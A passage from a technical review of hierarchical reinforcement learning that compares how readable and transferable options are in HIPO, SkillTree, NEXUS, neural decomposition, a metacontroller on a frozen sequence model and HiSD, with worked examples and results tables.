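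The puck example makes it plausible that a single option was useful, but the agents received several. Kamat and Precup's agents also coped well when their tasks changed, but every part of them kept training. A cleaner test would give a new agent one frozen option plus the primitive actions. The comparison agent would get an untrained option that lasts equally long, because Nachum and colleagues found that simply sticking to one behaviour helps exploration. None of the experiments above includes this control.

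A more basic obstacle is that an option's inputs may mean something different in a new task. For example, an option that takes its position on a map of one building as input can't use that map in another building. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) addresses this by describing states in terms of what would happen next. The paper appeared in April 2026, but the research ended in June 2021.

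Vereecken and colleagues start from a list of outcomes that several tasks have in common, such as stepping on a green or a red tile. They describe each state by the outcomes to expect after various sequences of actions. If moving left and then down leads to an ordinary tile and then a green one, this part of the description is the same in any building. Skills that take these predictions as input can run wherever the predictions match. The researchers report that skills learned from demonstrations considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

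The method needs a list of suitable outcomes and a way of predicting them, and the researchers assume for most of the paper that the agent already has accurate predictions. Even when the predictions match, the best behaviour may differ between tasks. In their example, a green tile is worth 10 in both tasks, but a red tile is worth −10 in the first and −1 in the second. If the agent can reach green in two steps by crossing red or in five by going around, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the detour is worth about 6.6 in either task, while crossing red is worth −1 in the first and 8 in the second. A skill that always takes the detour would still reach the green tile in the second task, but crossing red would be better.

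## Written rules and named goals: HIPO, SkillTree and NEXUS

Most of the agents described so far learn their options first, and people then try to interpret them. Researchers can also build part of an agent in a form people can already read, such as a program, a decision tree or a list of rules. In HIPO, the options are programs, and a neural network chooses among them. SkillTree uses a decision tree to choose among neural skills. The skills in NEXUS are also neural, but each has a written reward, and a few written rules can determine which one runs.

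### Options written as programs

Programs and options have a similar structure. Klissarov and colleagues compare options to Hoare logic, a formal system from 1969 for checking that programs are correct. It gives each command one condition that must hold before it runs and another that will hold afterwards. These correspond to an option's initiation set and termination condition.

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (HIPO), went further and made the options themselves programs. They used Karel, a grid world in which a robot can move forward, turn, and pick up or put down markers. The robot can check whether the next cell ahead, to its left or to its right is clear, and whether its own cell contains a marker. A small programming language combines these actions and checks using "if", "while" and "repeat". One of the programs that Lin and colleagues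 use as an illustration is:

```
def run():
    if markerPresent():
        pickMarker()
    else:
        move()
```

Each time this program runs, the robot picks up a marker if its cell contains one and otherwise tries to move forward. Anyone who can read the program can predict this for a grid they have never seen, and can see that the robot doesn't check for a wall before moving. In the earlier example of the moved doorway, observers wrongly expected option B to find the new gap. If B had been a program, they could have read it to see whether it checks for a gap or heads for a fixed place.

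A program can start anywhere. It stops after its last line or once it has made 220 function calls.

### Searching for programs that differ and fit together

Lin and colleagues first train an encoder and a decoder on 35,000 random programs. The encoder turns a program into a list of 256 numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into a program. The training also pushes programs that behave alike towards similar lists. The search for an option then works as follows:

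1. Start with a random list of numbers and make 64 variants by adding noise.
2. Decode each variant into a program, run it on the task and score it.
3. Average the best 5 percent of the variants, and make new variants around that average.
4. Repeat until the score stops improving, for up to 1,000 rounds.

This is known as the cross-entropy method. Running it several times can produce much the same program each time, so HIPO multiplies each candidate's return by a diversity term,

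1/(1 + eᶜ),

where c is the highest cosine similarity between the candidate's list of numbers and that of any program already chosen. The term is 0.27 for a copy, 0.50 for a program whose numbers are unrelated to the others, and 0.73 for one whose numbers point the opposite way. A copy that earns 0.9 therefore scores 0.24, slightly less than an unrelated program that earns 0.5, which scores 0.25.

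HIPO multiplies a program's reward by its diversity, so a program that earns nothing scores 0 however different it is. This avoids a weakness of the Hellinger regulariser, which also rewards differences between options that never run. The diversity term also avoids the label-swapping problem because it compares whole programs rather than options one state at a time. However, it measures only how much the encoder's numbers for the programs differ, and two programs with quite different numbers can still move the robot in the same way.

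HIPO also tests whether programs are compatible by running each candidate in random sequences with the programs already chosen. It scores the candidate by the average return of these sequences instead of the candidate's own return. A candidate scores well only if it works from the positions where other programs leave the robot. This guards against options that work only from the exact cell where another option stops.

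### What the programs achieved on long tasks

Lin and colleagues designed five tasks that take more than 3,000 steps. In Seesaw, for example, collecting a marker in one room makes the next one appear in another room, up to 64 times. In Farmer, the robot has to fill a grid with markers, collect them and start again. The table gives average returns over five runs, where 1 means completing the whole task.

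| Agent | Seesaw | Up-N-Down | Farmer | Inf-DoorKey | Inf-Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPO | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| HIPO without diversity | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| HIPO without compatibility | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| HIPO's programs in random order | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| A single program (hill climbing) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
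| PPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Option-critic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Diversity and compatibility each raised the average in every task, although results for agents without them varied a lot between runs. When Lin and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 32 runs, HIPO's averages were 0.01 to 0.11 lower. HIPO also did better than earlier program-based agents when the researchers made tasks up to 16 times longer without training the agents further.

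Diversity clearly improved the return here, which is better evidence for it than Hyun and colleagues found. But diverse programs don't necessarily do separate tasks. In Inf-DoorKey, the robot must pick up markers in some rooms, put them down in others and move between rooms. According to Lin and colleagues, options 1 and 5 pick up markers, options 3, 4 and 5 put them down, and option 2 moves between rooms. A person can read all five programs and still not know why the agent needs three that put down markers.

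The agent's performance depends heavily on the neural network that chooses among the programs. In the row for random order, the agent uses the same programs but achieves almost nothing in four of the five tasks. Someone who has read every program therefore knows what each does but not how the agent solves the task.

To make the choices easier to follow, Lin and colleagues extract a diagram from the network. They round the network's encoding of each situation to one of a limited set of codes, then record which program follows which under each code. In Farmer this produces 31 codes, labelled O1 to O31. A person can follow the diagram's arrows from one program to the next, but a label such as O17 doesn't describe the game situations it stands for.

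In Inf-Harvester, where the robot only has to keep collecting markers, the best method was hill climbing, which makes small changes to a single program and keeps those that help. The resulting agent has no high-level policy and is readable throughout, so on this task HIPO's hierarchical agent was both less effective and harder to read.

In *InnateCoder* (2025), a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model like those behind chatbots) writes the programs that serve as options. With a limit of 100,000 episodes per test, the agent earned a higher average return on every Karel task in the comparison than three earlier methods, which did not include HIPO.

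### A decision tree that chooses among skills

A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests that ends in a decision. Small trees are easy to read, but a robot arm needs a continuous value for every joint at every step, and a tree that produced these values would be enormous. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the tree only to choose a skill, which a neural network then carries out for ten steps.

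They learn the skills from recordings of robot movements, made without any particular task in mind:

1. Cut the recordings into segments of ten steps.
2. Use an encoder network to turn each segment into a vector.
3. Replace this vector with the nearest one in a codebook, a fixed list of 8 or 16 vectors.
4. Train a second network to reproduce the recorded actions from the current state and the codebook vector.

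For example, if the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), every segment whose vector is closest to (1, 0), such as (0.8, 0.3), becomes (1, 0). Training adjusts both networks and the codebook. Unlike DIAYN, it does not reward the skills for being different, but a codebook of nearly identical vectors would reproduce the recordings badly.

Wen and colleagues then train the tree with reinforcement learning, which adjusts it in small steps. An ordinary yes/no test can't change gradually, so they start with a soft tree. Each of its tests calculates a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of going left. If the sum is 1.1, that probability is 0.75. Such a tree is hard to read because every test combines all the inputs, which in the kitchen tasks means 60 numbers.

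SkillTree therefore runs the trained soft tree, records which skill it chooses in which state, and fits an ordinary tree to the records, a kind of copying known as distillation. Each test in the new tree compares one number with a threshold.

The table gives the average number of subtasks completed in four tasks with simulated robot arms. In the kitchen and CALVIN tasks, the arm has to complete four subtasks, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle, in the right order. A leaf is an end point of the tree and specifies a skill.

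| Agent | Leaves | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural choice, continuous skills | none | 3.08 | 2.82 | 2.80 | 1.48 |
| Neural choice, codebook skills | none | 2.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary tree copying the first agent | 949–998 | 2.11 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| SkillTree, soft tree | 64 | 2.90 | 2.58 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| SkillTree, distilled tree | 64 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

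In these tasks the readable tree did about as well as a neural network. It benefited from Wen and colleagues' decision to discard runs that had completed too few subtasks before distillation. With the same filter, the ordinary tree still completed fewer than 1.5 subtasks on average in every task.

For the first kitchen task, SkillTree also shows a tree with only seven tests, which completed 3.03 subtasks on average. It reaches any decision in three comparisons. A person can check, for instance, that it ignores the 30 of its 60 inputs that describe the task and shouldn't affect the choice. But one of its tests compares object coordinate 10 with 0.01, which means little without a key, and each leaf gives only the number of a skill.

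To find out what the numbers stand for, Wen and colleagues held each of the 16 skills fixed and measured how often it completed each of seven kitchen subtasks. Different skills completed different subtasks, with varying success. This kind of test, which Hyun and colleagues' Swimmer experiment lacked, could still miss some uses of a skill. For example, a skill that can switch on the light only once the arm has reached the right part of the kitchen may look useless when run alone from the start.

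SkillTree needs recordings to learn from, and its tree isn't suited to camera images. People can read how the tree chooses among skills, but they have to work out what the skills do from tests like this one.

### Neural skills with written goals

NEXUS, designed by Emunds and colleagues, names its skills before training. Each skill has its own neural network and a reward written as a short piece of code about objects in the game. In Seaquest, the surfacing skill earns a reward when the submarine refills its oxygen.

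Every skill learns from every step, even when another skill is in control. If the submarine picks up a diver while fighting, the rescue skill can learn from that. Because the skills have separate networks, someone could retrain one without changing the weights of the rest, although Emunds and colleagues don't report trying this.

Unlike an ordinary option, a skill in NEXUS has no termination function. The agent chooses again at every step, in one of three ways:

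- **By a learned value function.** A network estimates how much game reward each skill would lead to, and the agent picks the highest.
- **By rules.** In Seaquest, the submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers it can carry. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it rescues a diver if one is available, and if not, it fights.
- **By both.** Rules decide which skills are allowed, and the value function picks one of them. Fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed when a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed when oxygen is low or the submarine is full.

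Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with flat agents and with a hierarchical agent that had no separate rewards for its skills, running each six times. In Seaquest, the other agents mostly got good at shooting, which earns points quickly, while the NEXUS agents improved more evenly at fighting, rescuing and surfacing. They measured this with the rewards written for each skill, which only NEXUS trains on, so it was likely to have some advantage.

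NEXUS also tests flat agents trained on the same written rewards, either added together or switched on and off by the same rules. These agents learned individual behaviours, such as surfacing, but performed far worse overall than the NEXUS agent. Separate skills therefore helped even when both kinds of agent had the same written goals.

### How much do rule counts measure?

Emunds and colleagues measured readability by counting rules and the checks needed for a decision, rather than asking people. They compared NEXUS with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose primitive actions such as moving up or firing left.

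| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions in total | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, rules | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| NEXUS, rules and value function | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

The last column gives the average number of checks over the possible outcomes. In the NEXUS rules, surfacing because of low oxygen takes 1 check, fighting a nearby enemy takes 3, and rescuing a diver and fighting by default take 4 each, so the average is 12/4 = 3. NUDGE goes through its rules in order, so reaching the last one takes all 46 checks. The average treats every outcome as equally likely, although some may occur far more often than others.

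A reader needs 23.56 checks to follow NUDGE's rules and only three to follow NEXUS's, but NUDGE's rules show which button the agent will press. NEXUS's rules show only the agent's current goal, because the skill's neural network chooses the button.

More seriously, the count of checks is lowest for the version of NEXUS that combines rules with a value function, even though its choices are harder to predict. The rescue skill ran in about 20 percent of steps, which was 30 percent of the steps in which the rules allowed it, so the rules allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of all steps. They always allow fighting too, so the value function made the final choice in all of these steps. Someone reading only the rules could not tell which of the two skills the submarine would use in those steps.

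The value function also does useful work. When Emunds and colleagues replaced its choices with random ones among the allowed skills, performance dropped noticeably.

### Seaquest without enemies

Emunds and colleagues then tested the trained agents in easier versions of the games, including a version of Seaquest with no enemies. A reader of the pure rules can predict that the submarine should go for any available diver, because the rule for nearby enemies no longer applies. The table compares the average results with and without enemies. BlendRL, another earlier system, combines rules for primitive actions with a neural policy, and PQN is the flat method that NEXUS builds on.

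| Agent | Score | Divers | Score, no enemies | Divers, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |
| NEXUS, value function | 2,101 | 9.2 | 0 | 6.7 |
| NEXUS, rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 9,417 | 41.0 |
| NEXUS, rules and value function | 2,186 | 10.8 | 2,483 | 15.3 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 113 | 7.3 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 24,756 | 55.6 |

With pure rules, NEXUS collected more than three times as many divers as before, as a reader of its rules would have expected. With the value function alone, it scored nothing, even though its skills had the same written rewards. With both, it scored more than with the value function alone but much less than with pure rules, probably because it could always choose to fight and had learned its value function in a game full of enemies.

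BlendRL had an even higher average score, but the standard deviation was larger than the average. Emunds and colleagues attribute its success to detailed hand-written rules, which take much more work to produce than those of NEXUS.

Rules didn't make the agents robust in every game. In Kangaroo, the player climbs a series of platforms to reach a baby kangaroo. When the researchers removed all threats, the agent with pure rules went from completing 84 percent of the level to 52 percent. The paper's text describes this drop as small, but it was 32 percentage points and left the agent behind the one with only a value function, which completed 59 percent. The agent with both rules and a value function fell from 86 to 72 percent.

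All of these agents received the objects and their positions directly, without having to find them in the image. In Seaquest, every agent did much worse when errors were introduced only at test time, with 10 percent of objects missing and positions shifted slightly. NEXUS lost little performance when it had also trained with these errors.

The language model GPT-4o proposed most of the skills, rewards and rules in July 2025, but Emunds and colleagues had to correct them. For Seaquest, they cut the four proposed skills to three, changed the rewards, set distances and oxygen levels, and reordered the rules. For Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and makes tools, they wrote the rewards themselves.

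### Mixing goals instead of choosing one

NEXUS pursues one named goal at a time, whereas the agent in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) can mix goals. Its high-level policy sets a weight for each of five written rewards, and a single low-level policy takes the weights as input and is trained to maximise the weighted sum. In the dungeon game NetHack, the rewards are for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience.

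Each weight can take one of three values, so the agent has 3⁵ = 243 settings to choose from, although some are equivalent. An earlier method gave each option a single reward, so it had only five options. After 40 billion training steps, the agent that mixed rewards scored higher, averaged over five runs. It also generally improved as the number of rewards increased from two to five, while the agent with one reward per option got worse. Changing how far ahead the high-level policy looked made little difference, so Matthews and colleagues attribute the gain to better exploration, in line with what Nachum and colleagues found for other hierarchies.

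An option with a weight of 1 for exploring, 0.5 for eating and 0 for the rest may be hard to name, even though its weights are easy to read. Matthews and colleagues point out that a reward doesn't have to produce sensible behaviour by itself, and that mixing even two can produce behaviour that neither produces alone. Unlike the components of a DUSDi code, these rewards may interact, and if they do, describing each of the five separately won't explain the behaviour under all 243 weight settings.

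This is a concern about the design, since Matthews and colleagues didn't study interpretability. Many of the mixtures may look much the same. The duration of each option is unusually clear, because the high-level policy also chooses how long it will run, from 1 to 128 steps. An observer who sees the choice knows exactly when the option will end.

### Supplied and discovered meaning

All of these systems get part of their meaning from people, though some get much more than others.

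| System | What people supply | What training finds |
|---|---|---|
| HIPO | A programming language and a task reward | The programs and how to choose among them |
| SkillTree | Recorded movements and a task reward | The skills and the tree |
| NEXUS with pure rules | Objects, skill rewards and rules | How to carry out each skill |
| Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces | Five rewards | Useful mixtures and how to pursue them |

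One can object that this avoids the question of whether options that an agent discovers for itself are readable. "Surface" is readable because a person chose the word before training began, and the rules that make NEXUS easy to follow aren't learned. Supplying names and rules also requires someone who already knows how to divide up the task. Seaquest comes with a manual that explains how to play, but a new problem may not. HIPO is less open to this objection because its search finds the programs, although people decide what the robot can check and do.

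Researchers can also supply meaning through a prompt. In one version of *InnateCoder*, they tell the foundation model to place a marker in each of the four corners. In another, they say only that the reward depends on what the robot does in the grid. The researchers supply more of the programs' meaning in the first version, even if the model writes every line.

A written goal can be wrong, but people can check it and often find the mistake before training. For example, GPT-4o proposed a function for Seaquest that calculated the number of collected divers as six minus the number in view. With no divers in view, the submarine would count as full and head for the surface. Emunds and colleagues' final version uses the game's own count.

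The name "fight enemies" is still narrower than what the skill learns to do. The final version of its reward gives 1 point whenever the game score rises and takes 1 away when the player loses a life. But the agent with pure rules still scored 9,417 in the game without enemies, so the score must also rise for other reasons, such as delivering divers. Readers can see this mismatch in the written reward, whereas a skill from DIAYN has no written goal to compare with its name.

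The rules and rewards don't reveal how a skill's network will act. For example, a rescue skill would earn the same reward whether it approached a diver from above or below. Emunds and colleagues left a study with human users for future work, so it is unknown how much the written parts help people in practice. Such a study could pause the game, show people the rules and rewards, and ask which skill will run next and which way the submarine will move. With pure rules, most people could probably work out the skill but would have to guess the direction.

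## Options extracted from networks trained without them

HIPO, SkillTree and NEXUS all include options in their design. Researchers can also train a network without options, or record an agent's behaviour, and look for options afterwards. If this produces good options, training may not need a term that makes options differ from each other, and researchers could extract options from existing agents.

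### The smaller policies inside a network

In *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) decompose policy networks made of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is a single weighted sum of the network's inputs.

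Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons. Writing u for 2x₁ + x₂, neuron 1 calculates u + 1 and neuron 2 calculates 1 − u. The network takes the first of two actions with probability

σ(1 − output of neuron 1 + output of neuron 2),

where σ turns any number into a probability and σ(0) is 0.5. The same network can be drawn as a tree that branches on whether neuron 1 is on and then on whether neuron 2 is on. It has four end points:

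| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Probability of first action | Prefers first action when |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | σ(1) | always |
| off | on | σ(2 − u) | u < 2 |
| on | off | σ(−u) | u < 0 |
| on | on | σ(1 − 2u) | u < 0.5 |

In the full network, the inputs determine which row applies. Alikhasi and Lelis instead treat each part of the tree as a policy that can run in any state. In effect, they force each of the two neurons on, force it off or leave it to depend on the inputs, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 sub-policies, including the original network.

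The trained network never uses the first row, because both neurons are off only if u is at most −1 and at least 1, which is impossible, but the row is still a candidate for an option. The nine candidates also contain many duplicates. Because the options always take the preferred action, the nine sub-policies reduce to the four in the last column.

A policy network with one hidden layer of d neurons has 3ᵈ sub-policies, which is 729 for six neurons and about 7 × 10²³ for fifty. Alikhasi and Lelis therefore trained policies with only six hidden neurons so that they could evaluate every sub-policy. If they had found no useful options, they could have concluded that the networks contained none. A network of ordinary size would require a search that evaluates only some of the sub-policies and could miss useful options.

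### Keeping the options that shorten old solutions

Each sub-policy becomes an option by running for a fixed number of steps, anything from one step to the length of the longest recorded solution. The options can start in any state. To choose among the thousands of candidates, Alikhasi and Lelis estimate how long an agent that picks at random would take to reproduce the solution to a task it has already learned. This quantity, the Levin loss, is

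(steps in the solution) × (number of choices available)^(number of decisions).

The test environment is ComboGrid, where the agent has three buttons and each move takes a particular sequence of four presses. Three moves down take 12 presses, so the loss is 12 × 3¹², or about 6.4 million. An option that performs the whole "down" sequence reduces the loss to 12 × 4³ = 768. Adding a copy of that option raises it to 12 × 5³ = 1,500, because the agent still makes three decisions but now has five choices at each.

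The algorithm adds the option that lowers the loss most and stops when no addition helps. It scores each option on solutions to tasks other than the one the option came from, so an option that only replays an old solution is unlikely to be selected. The Levin loss penalises duplicate options and options that never help, even though it has no diversity term.

### Transfer to larger mazes

For the main test, Alikhasi and Lelis trained networks on three small mazes with one wall each and extracted options from them. New agents then had to find a goal in a four-rooms maze of 19 by 19 cells, seeing only the 5 by 5 cells in front of them. PPO without options failed to learn a good policy. When the goal was in the agent's own room, several competing agents also did well, including those given options made from the undivided networks. When the goal was in a room that did not adjoin the agent's, only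 the agents with extracted options learned an optimal policy. In one such run, options cut the number of decisions from 39 to 10.

In ComboGrid, most methods did about equally well on the smallest grid, but on the largest, agents with extracted options learned faster than all the others. Alikhasi and Lelis also included a control that most transfer experiments lack, in which another agent had four options, one for each direction of movement, but each option was a random sequence of six button presses. That agent did worse, so the benefit probably doesn't come only from sticking to one behaviour for a while.

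Two details weaken the comparison. Alikhasi and Lelis discarded the worst 6 of each method's 30 runs before averaging, which hides some failures. The option-critic and two other competing methods also started from scratch on the new mazes, whereas the extracted options came from earlier training. Dividing the networks did help in the fairest comparison, which is with options from undivided networks.

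The options are only partly readable. On the smallest ComboGrid, they match the four moves, except that one performs only part of a move to the left. On the next size up, one option makes a complete move, down or right depending on the state. Another lasts two presses, and running it twice can either move the agent up or finish a move to the left and begin a move up. The Levin loss counts decisions, so it does not favor options that stop at the end of a move.

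### A controller for a frozen sequence model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, worked with larger networks and left them intact. They first trained sequence models, the kind of network behind chatbots, to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The agents either moved around a small grid or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and had to visit coloured cells in a set order. The recordings contained observations and actions but no goals or rewards.

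The models still learned something about goals. A linear classifier identified the current subgoal from activity in the grid model's middle layers about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among the four subgoals. A perfect score is impossible because an agent's first few steps often fit several subgoals.

The researchers then froze the model and attached a second network, the metacontroller, to a middle layer. The metacontroller holds a code z and converts it into a matrix U, which changes the layer's activity from e to e + Ue. At each step, it also proposes a new code z̃ and calculates a switch β between 0 and 1:

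new z = β z̃ + (1 − β) old z.

The switch β acts as a termination function. If the old code is 1 and the proposal is −1, a β of 0.05 gives 0.9, almost no change, while a β of 0.95 gives −0.9.

The metacontroller learns when to switch without being told. During training it receives the whole recording, including what the agent does later, and learns to adjust the frozen model so that the model predicts the recorded actions better. A penalty with weight α grows with the amount of information in the proposed codes. When β is close to 0, the proposed code has no effect, so it can be pure noise, which adds nothing to the penalty. Suppose a 100-step recording has three subgoals and specifying each takes 2 units of information. The penalty is 6α if the metacontroller switches only when the subgoal changes, and 200α if it specifies the code again at every step. The penalty thus works much like the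 compression measure of Jiang and colleagues.

After training, β was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the switches coincided with changes of subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call the resulting division of the recordings "essentially perfect" and illustrate it with three recordings from each environment.

### When the base model keeps learning

The result depends on freezing the base model. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it together with the metacontroller, most values of α led to option collapse, in which one option does everything. The metacontroller switched once, at the very beginning, and kept the same code to the end.

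The collapse may occur because a base model that is still being trained learns to carry out a whole plan from a single code. A frozen model has already learned to pursue one subgoal at a time, so the metacontroller has to supply a new code for each. Joint training did minimise its loss, so the collapse wasn't a failure to learn. As with the option-critic, the objective alone didn't favour the division a person would choose.

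The researchers then used the codes for reinforcement learning. They replaced the part of the metacontroller that sees the future with a policy that picks a code from past activity only when the switch opens. The test task in the grid was a sequence of six subgoals, twice as long as any in the recordings. Every transition between subgoals was new. The agent received a single reward for completing the whole sequence.

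Agents that chose codes achieved a high success rate. The alternatives all failed within a million episodes:

- **Fine-tuning the base model's actions.** Random variation in single actions completed the task about once in a million attempts, which gave the agent almost nothing to learn from.
- **CompILE.** This earlier method also learns options from recordings.
- **A metacontroller trained together with the base model.**
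- **A metacontroller forced to switch at every step.**

The last of these agents started with a high success rate but did not improve. Holding a code for many steps therefore seems to have helped the agent both explore and work out which choices had earned the reward. Nachum and colleagues had found mainly the exploration benefit in other hierarchies.

These results cover 30 runs per method. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that the environments were simple and controlled. The tasks consist entirely of subgoals that the experts pursued one after another, so a good way to divide them existed. For the robot, the plotted success rates are relative to the expert's rate of 70 percent.

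### Recordings as sentences

*Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSD, a method that needs even less information because it uses only observations, without actions or rewards. HiSD assigns each frame of a recording one of K labels so that frames with the same label look alike and neighbouring frames tend to share a label. Another term in its objective weakly encourages the overall use of the labels to match a target, typically equal use. This term resembles the sparsity penalty in OptionGAN, but HiSD has no term that directly rewards differences between skills.

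The second stage uses an algorithm called Sequitur to find repeated sequences of labels. Sequitur replaces any pair of symbols that occurs twice with a new symbol, and removes new symbols that it uses only once. Suppose one recording is "wood, table, pickaxe, stone" and another is "wood, table, pickaxe". Sequitur creates a routine R for "wood, table, pickaxe", and the recordings become "R, stone" and "R". If a labelling error turns the second recording into "wood, table, wood, pickaxe", the shared routine shrinks to "wood, table".

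Harvey and colleagues tested HiSD on 500 recordings per task from Craftax, a two-dimensional game about gathering resources and making tools, and from the full version of Minecraft. They compared its labels with those from a program that tracks events such as a change in the player's inventory. The score is the number of frames that a discovered label and a true skill share, divided by the number of frames that either covers. If a skill spans frames 1 to 10 and the label covers frames 6 to 15, they share 5 of the 15 frames, so the score is 33 percent.

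The table gives averages over five runs. The last two columns give HiSD's scores when the evaluator matches labels to skills separately for each recording and when it uses one matching for all recordings. The main HiSD score is the average of these two.

| Task | Skills | HiSD | OMPN | CompILE | HiSD, matched per recording | HiSD, one matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 2 | 63% | 75% | 76% | 68% | 58% |
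| Stone pickaxe, fixed order | 5 | 66% | 30% | 45% | 67% | 65% |
| Stone pickaxe, varied order | 5 | 59% | 27% | 32% | 63% | 56% |
| Mixed tasks | 5 | 62% | 49% | 56% | 71% | 53% |
| Minecraft, grouped skills | 14 | 38% | 14% | 6% | 43% | 33% |
| Minecraft, all skills | 44 | 31% | 14% | 6% | 49% | 12% |

HiSD did better than the two methods it was compared with in every task except the simplest, even though both were also given the actions and the correct order of the skills. In Minecraft with all 44 skills, its score fell from 49 to 12 percent when each label had to keep the same meaning across recordings. Rare skills probably explain part of the drop. The rest seems to come from the label-swapping problem again, so a person who had learned what label 7 meant in one recording could easily be wrong about it in another.

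HiSD also needs a good guess at K, the number of labels. Harvey and colleagues' single-run test shows that its score sometimes falls sharply when K is too high, although they describe it as robust in that case. In the fixed-order pickaxe task, the score was 78 percent with the correct five labels, 47 percent with six and 76 percent with seven. In the wood and stone task, it fell from 72 to 40 percent with one label too many.

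The grammar is most affected by labelling errors. In the fixed-order pickaxe task, the true labels give the same tree of routines for all 500 recordings. HiSD produced 36 different trees, and OMPN, which also builds hierarchies, produced 500. In Minecraft, HiSD produced a different tree for every recording. With grouped skills, its trees averaged 84 nodes, compared with 21 for the true labels. Harvey and colleagues suggest replacing Sequitur with a probabilistic grammar that could tolerate noise.

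### Turning segments into options

Harvey and colleagues needed the recorded actions to get working options, because video labels alone can't control an agent. For each skill, they trained a separate network to imitate those actions and classifiers to recognise where the skill may start and stop. These options have all three parts of the original triple, and someone could retrain one without changing the weights of the others. Harvey and colleagues don't report removing or retraining individual options.

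The stopping rule was the weakest part. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false detections, the Craftax classifiers scored 0.88 for starts and 0.53 for stops. In Minecraft, the score for stops was only 0.11, so the researchers used a time limit instead.

They then trained a policy over options to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax, which is one stage of the stone pickaxe task. Each routine from the grammar was a single option that ran its parts in order. Agents with these routines came close to the maximum reward of 1 within about 30,000 steps, sooner than agents with only the single skills. Both averaged 0.97 by the end of training, so the routines sped up learning but did not raise the final average reward. PPO with only primitive actions failed.

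Routines can also make agents perform worse. When the options were learned from only 200 recordings, agents with routines averaged 0.11 and those with single skills 0.84, probably because one badly learned skill spoils every routine that contains it. With 250 recordings, the averages were 0.94 and 0.84. Results varied a lot between runs, most of which either solved the task or earned nothing. In Minecraft, agents with routines collected a log in half of their attempts, while agents with options based on the true labels always succeeded.

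### Does a match with known subgoals make an option readable?

Like DCI, a score for agreement with known subgoals requires someone to supply the right answers, so it measures whether training recovered a division that people already had in mind. A high score is good evidence that options can specialise without a diversity term, but weaker evidence that people can understand them.

An option can be easy to interpret and still score badly. Suppose an agent always collects wood for ten frames and then builds a table for ten, and a single option does both. "Collects wood, then builds a table" describes this option perfectly, but the option scores only 50 percent when matched to "wood". No other option is left to match "table", which scores 0, so the average is 25 percent.

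The opposite error matters more, because a label can match a subgoal in every recording only because both depend on something else, such as what the agent sees when it stands next to a tree. An option trained on frames from those recordings may then do something unexpected when a tree is in view but the agent needs stone. To find out, one has to run the option in a situation like that.

Kobayashi and colleagues did something similar with their robot. They let the metacontroller pick codes at random, noted which code was active when the robot reached, say, the blue cell, and labelled that code "go to blue". They then imposed the code partway through runs in other layouts. The robot reached the named cell 36 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent without the code. For a transition between cells that never occurred in the recordings, the success rate rose from 10 to 24 percent.

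The codes have the intended effect, but someone who relied on the label would have been wrong in almost two out of three runs. Some of these errors come from the labels themselves, since a robot sometimes reaches the blue cell whatever its code is. When the researchers instead trained one controller for each subgoal using the true labels, and switched between them by hand, the robot completed new sequences at a high rate, so a person can evidently direct the frozen model to chosen subgoals. The metacontroller learned to detect when the robot's goal changes, but its codes identify the new goal much less reliably.
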